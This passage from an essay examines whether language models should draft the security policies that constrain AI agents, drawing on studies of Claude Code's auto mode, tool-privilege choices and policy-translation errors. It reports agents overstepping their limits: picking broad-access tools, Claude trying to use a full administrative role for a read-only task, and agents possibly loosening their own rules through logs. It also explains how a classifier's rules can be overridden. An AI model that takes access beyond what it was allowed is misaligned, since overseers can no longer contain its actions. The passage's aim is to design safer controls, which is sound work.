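One argument for letting models write the rules is that many rules that matter to developers do not fit any existing control. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared security rules in CLAUDE.md files, which contain a project's instructions for Claude Code, with the product's built-in controls. An automated classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules. When people checked a sample, only 35% of those matches were correct, which suggests that the true share is about 6%. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on a file's content, which a permission pattern does not inspect, but a model can at least try to apply the rule.

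A model can try to apply rules that formal rules cannot express, but trying to apply a rule is weaker than enforcing it. Auto mode's misses show that a model can have the right instruction and still allow a prohibited action. A specialized program, such as a scanner that recognizes passwords and keys, could also handle some of these rules. Coverage is therefore a good reason to let a model judge what cannot be written formally, but not to let it enforce a refund limit, which can be.

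Another argument for letting models write the rules is that it saves labor. Tsai and Bagdasarian would ideally have a security expert write every policy, but no company can afford one for each task. Ordinary users don't write rules well. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote standing rules for an assistant saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18.0, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the setup. A model that reviewed each action blocked 14.5 percentage points more of the unrequested actions than their rules did.

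Much of the work saved, however, comes from skipping review. If an employee gives an agent 40 tasks a day, a system like Conseca writes 40 policies, and nobody will read them all. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage a wrong policy can do.

Models may also find gaps in a text. AutoCedar checks whether a document's list of permissions is complete, and Claude Code has a command that has a model critique an organization's rules for the classifier. Anthropic says the command flags entries that are ambiguous, redundant or likely to block harmless actions, but its description does not mention entries that allow too much.

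But a model that writes a policy can also fill a gap without flagging it, as Amazon's translator did when it applied the bank's $50,000 limit to each session. The need to find gaps is a reason to have a model check a draft, but a person can still write the draft.

### The case against

The most familiar objection is that models make errors that look plausible. In the experiment by Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 44% of the rules that depended on a record's status lost that condition when generated with a direct prompt. A rule that should cover only pending requests then covers all of them, and the code still compiles. Better methods help, but even AutoCedar matched its reference policies in only 89% of cases.

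The models' error rates in the experiments on access rules described earlier show that their drafts need checking. But people also write faulty rules, as the firewalls Wool studied and Colorado's benefits system showed, and none of those experiments had people and models translate the same text, so they don't show whether people would write better drafts.

A related worry is that the author and the checker may share blind spots. This is likely in some products, such as Alibaba's coding agent Qwen Code, where the classifier uses the agent's own model unless the user chooses another, according to *Auto Mode* in its documentation. None of the access-rule experiments described earlier measured whether a model is more lenient toward rules it wrote itself.

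Auto mode provides some evidence on the other side. The classifier and the agent were both Claude models, yet the classifier caught most of the overstepping actions. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, and Anthropic attributes part of its performance to leaving these out. When Anthropic added them, the classifier did worse on overstepping actions, possibly because the agent's account of its behavior was persuasive. Two copies of one model may therefore check each other better if they have different information.

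Critics also worry that a model has an interest in looser rules. The closest evidence comes from a study of how models choose tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow-access tools and three broad-access tools, any of which could do the job. Six of the eleven models used a broad tool in more than 30% of cases, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in under 10%. Temporary failures made broad tool use more common. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in 5 cases, but switched to one in 13 cases after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two.

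In a case inside Anthropic, Claude came closer to writing a rule. According to Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

Neither result shows self-interest. A model may grant broad access because broad access is more likely to work, as hurried administrators do. No published study appears to have tested whether a model writes looser rules when told they will bind it. A simple test would be to give a model the same handbook several times and vary whether the prompt says the policy will bind that model, a different model or a human employee. A solver could then compare what the policies allow. If the policies for the model itself regularly allowed more, that would be direct evidence of self-interest.

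Rules could also end up looser even if the model has no motive to loosen them. If a company tries several drafts and keeps the one under which its agent completes the most tasks, it will tend to keep a permissive draft.

The remaining objection is that owners will stop understanding their own policies. This can easily happen, as AgentGuardian shows when its own caption describes a policy as much narrower than it was. If each task has its own policy, owners may have no stable text to learn. But hand-written policies can have the same problem, as FireMon's undocumented firewall rules suggest. A model could even improve owners' understanding by helping to explain the policy, as in PolicySummarizer. None of the studies described earlier followed owners for months after a model took over the writing, so a gradual loss of understanding is plausible but unmeasured.

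### Conditions for letting a model write

Under the accounting principle of *separation of duties*, an employee who requests a payment cannot also approve it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies a similar separation to agents. An authorized user, administrator or developer sets the policy, which belongs to the protected part of the system that the model must not be able to alter. A model can still help write the policy, under conditions that vary considerably in strength.

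Using a different model to check the rules helps with mistakes peculiar to the model that wrote them. It doesn't help when both models lack the same fact, such as what the head of support means by "small". Giving the checker different information from the writer may matter as much as using a different model.

**Limits that people set beforehand.** Let C be the requests that a human-written policy allows, and T those that a model's policy for one task allows. If the engine requires both policies to agree, the permit set is

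P = C ∩ T

Suppose the online shop's own policy caps refunds at $50, and a customer returns an $18 T-shirt. The model writes a policy that allows a refund of up to $18 on that order, which keeps the agent from accessing the laptop order. If the model mistakenly writes $500, the engine still refuses anything above $50. The model's mistakes can block legitimate actions or leave the agent with more access than it needs, but they can't allow anything the shop's policy forbids. Zhou and Zhang likewise describe the permission for a task as part of the user's authority, within the organization's policy. When the organization's policy limits the model's in this way, it seems reasonable to let a model write policies that nobody reads, provided that people have set those limits carefully.

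In auto mode, the equivalent of C is a fixed deny rule. Anthropic says these rules apply in every mode, even the one that skips permission prompts. The classifier's prose rules are weaker. A developer can override some of the organization's block rules by adding an exception, and a user can override them by explicitly asking for the exact action. Anthropic lists only one built-in rule as unconditional, and it concerns sending data outside.

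When a model drafts a change to a lasting policy, a solver can compare the draft with the old version and prove that it grants nothing new. A model could then tidy or tighten a policy with little risk of wrongly permitting something new. The proof doesn't remove wrong permissions that were already in the old version, and the method doesn't work for changes meant to grant access, such as refunds for the Swedish site. It also doesn't work for rules written in prose, because a sentence that a model interprets has no fixed set of permitted actions to compare.

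**Approval by the rule's owner.** An owner who has to approve every draft will soon stop reading them. Progent, another research system, requires approval only when a change expands what a policy allows, according to Zhou and Zhang. With the solver's check, the owner would see only the newly allowed requests, preferably one at a time. Approval also requires an owner, which the model-drafted hospital policy didn't have.

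An agent should not have write access to its own policy. Claude Code's auto mode blocks changes to permission settings by default, but a model applies that rule and can make a mistake. Keeping the policy under an account the agent cannot use is a stronger protection. Claude Code also ignores classifier settings stored inside a project, because a downloaded project could otherwise bring its own exceptions. An agent can still influence its rules without editing them. If a model drafts the next policy from logs of what the agent did, the draft can permit access that the agent used but didn't need. The policy's owner therefore needs to see which entries come from a decision and which come only from the logs.
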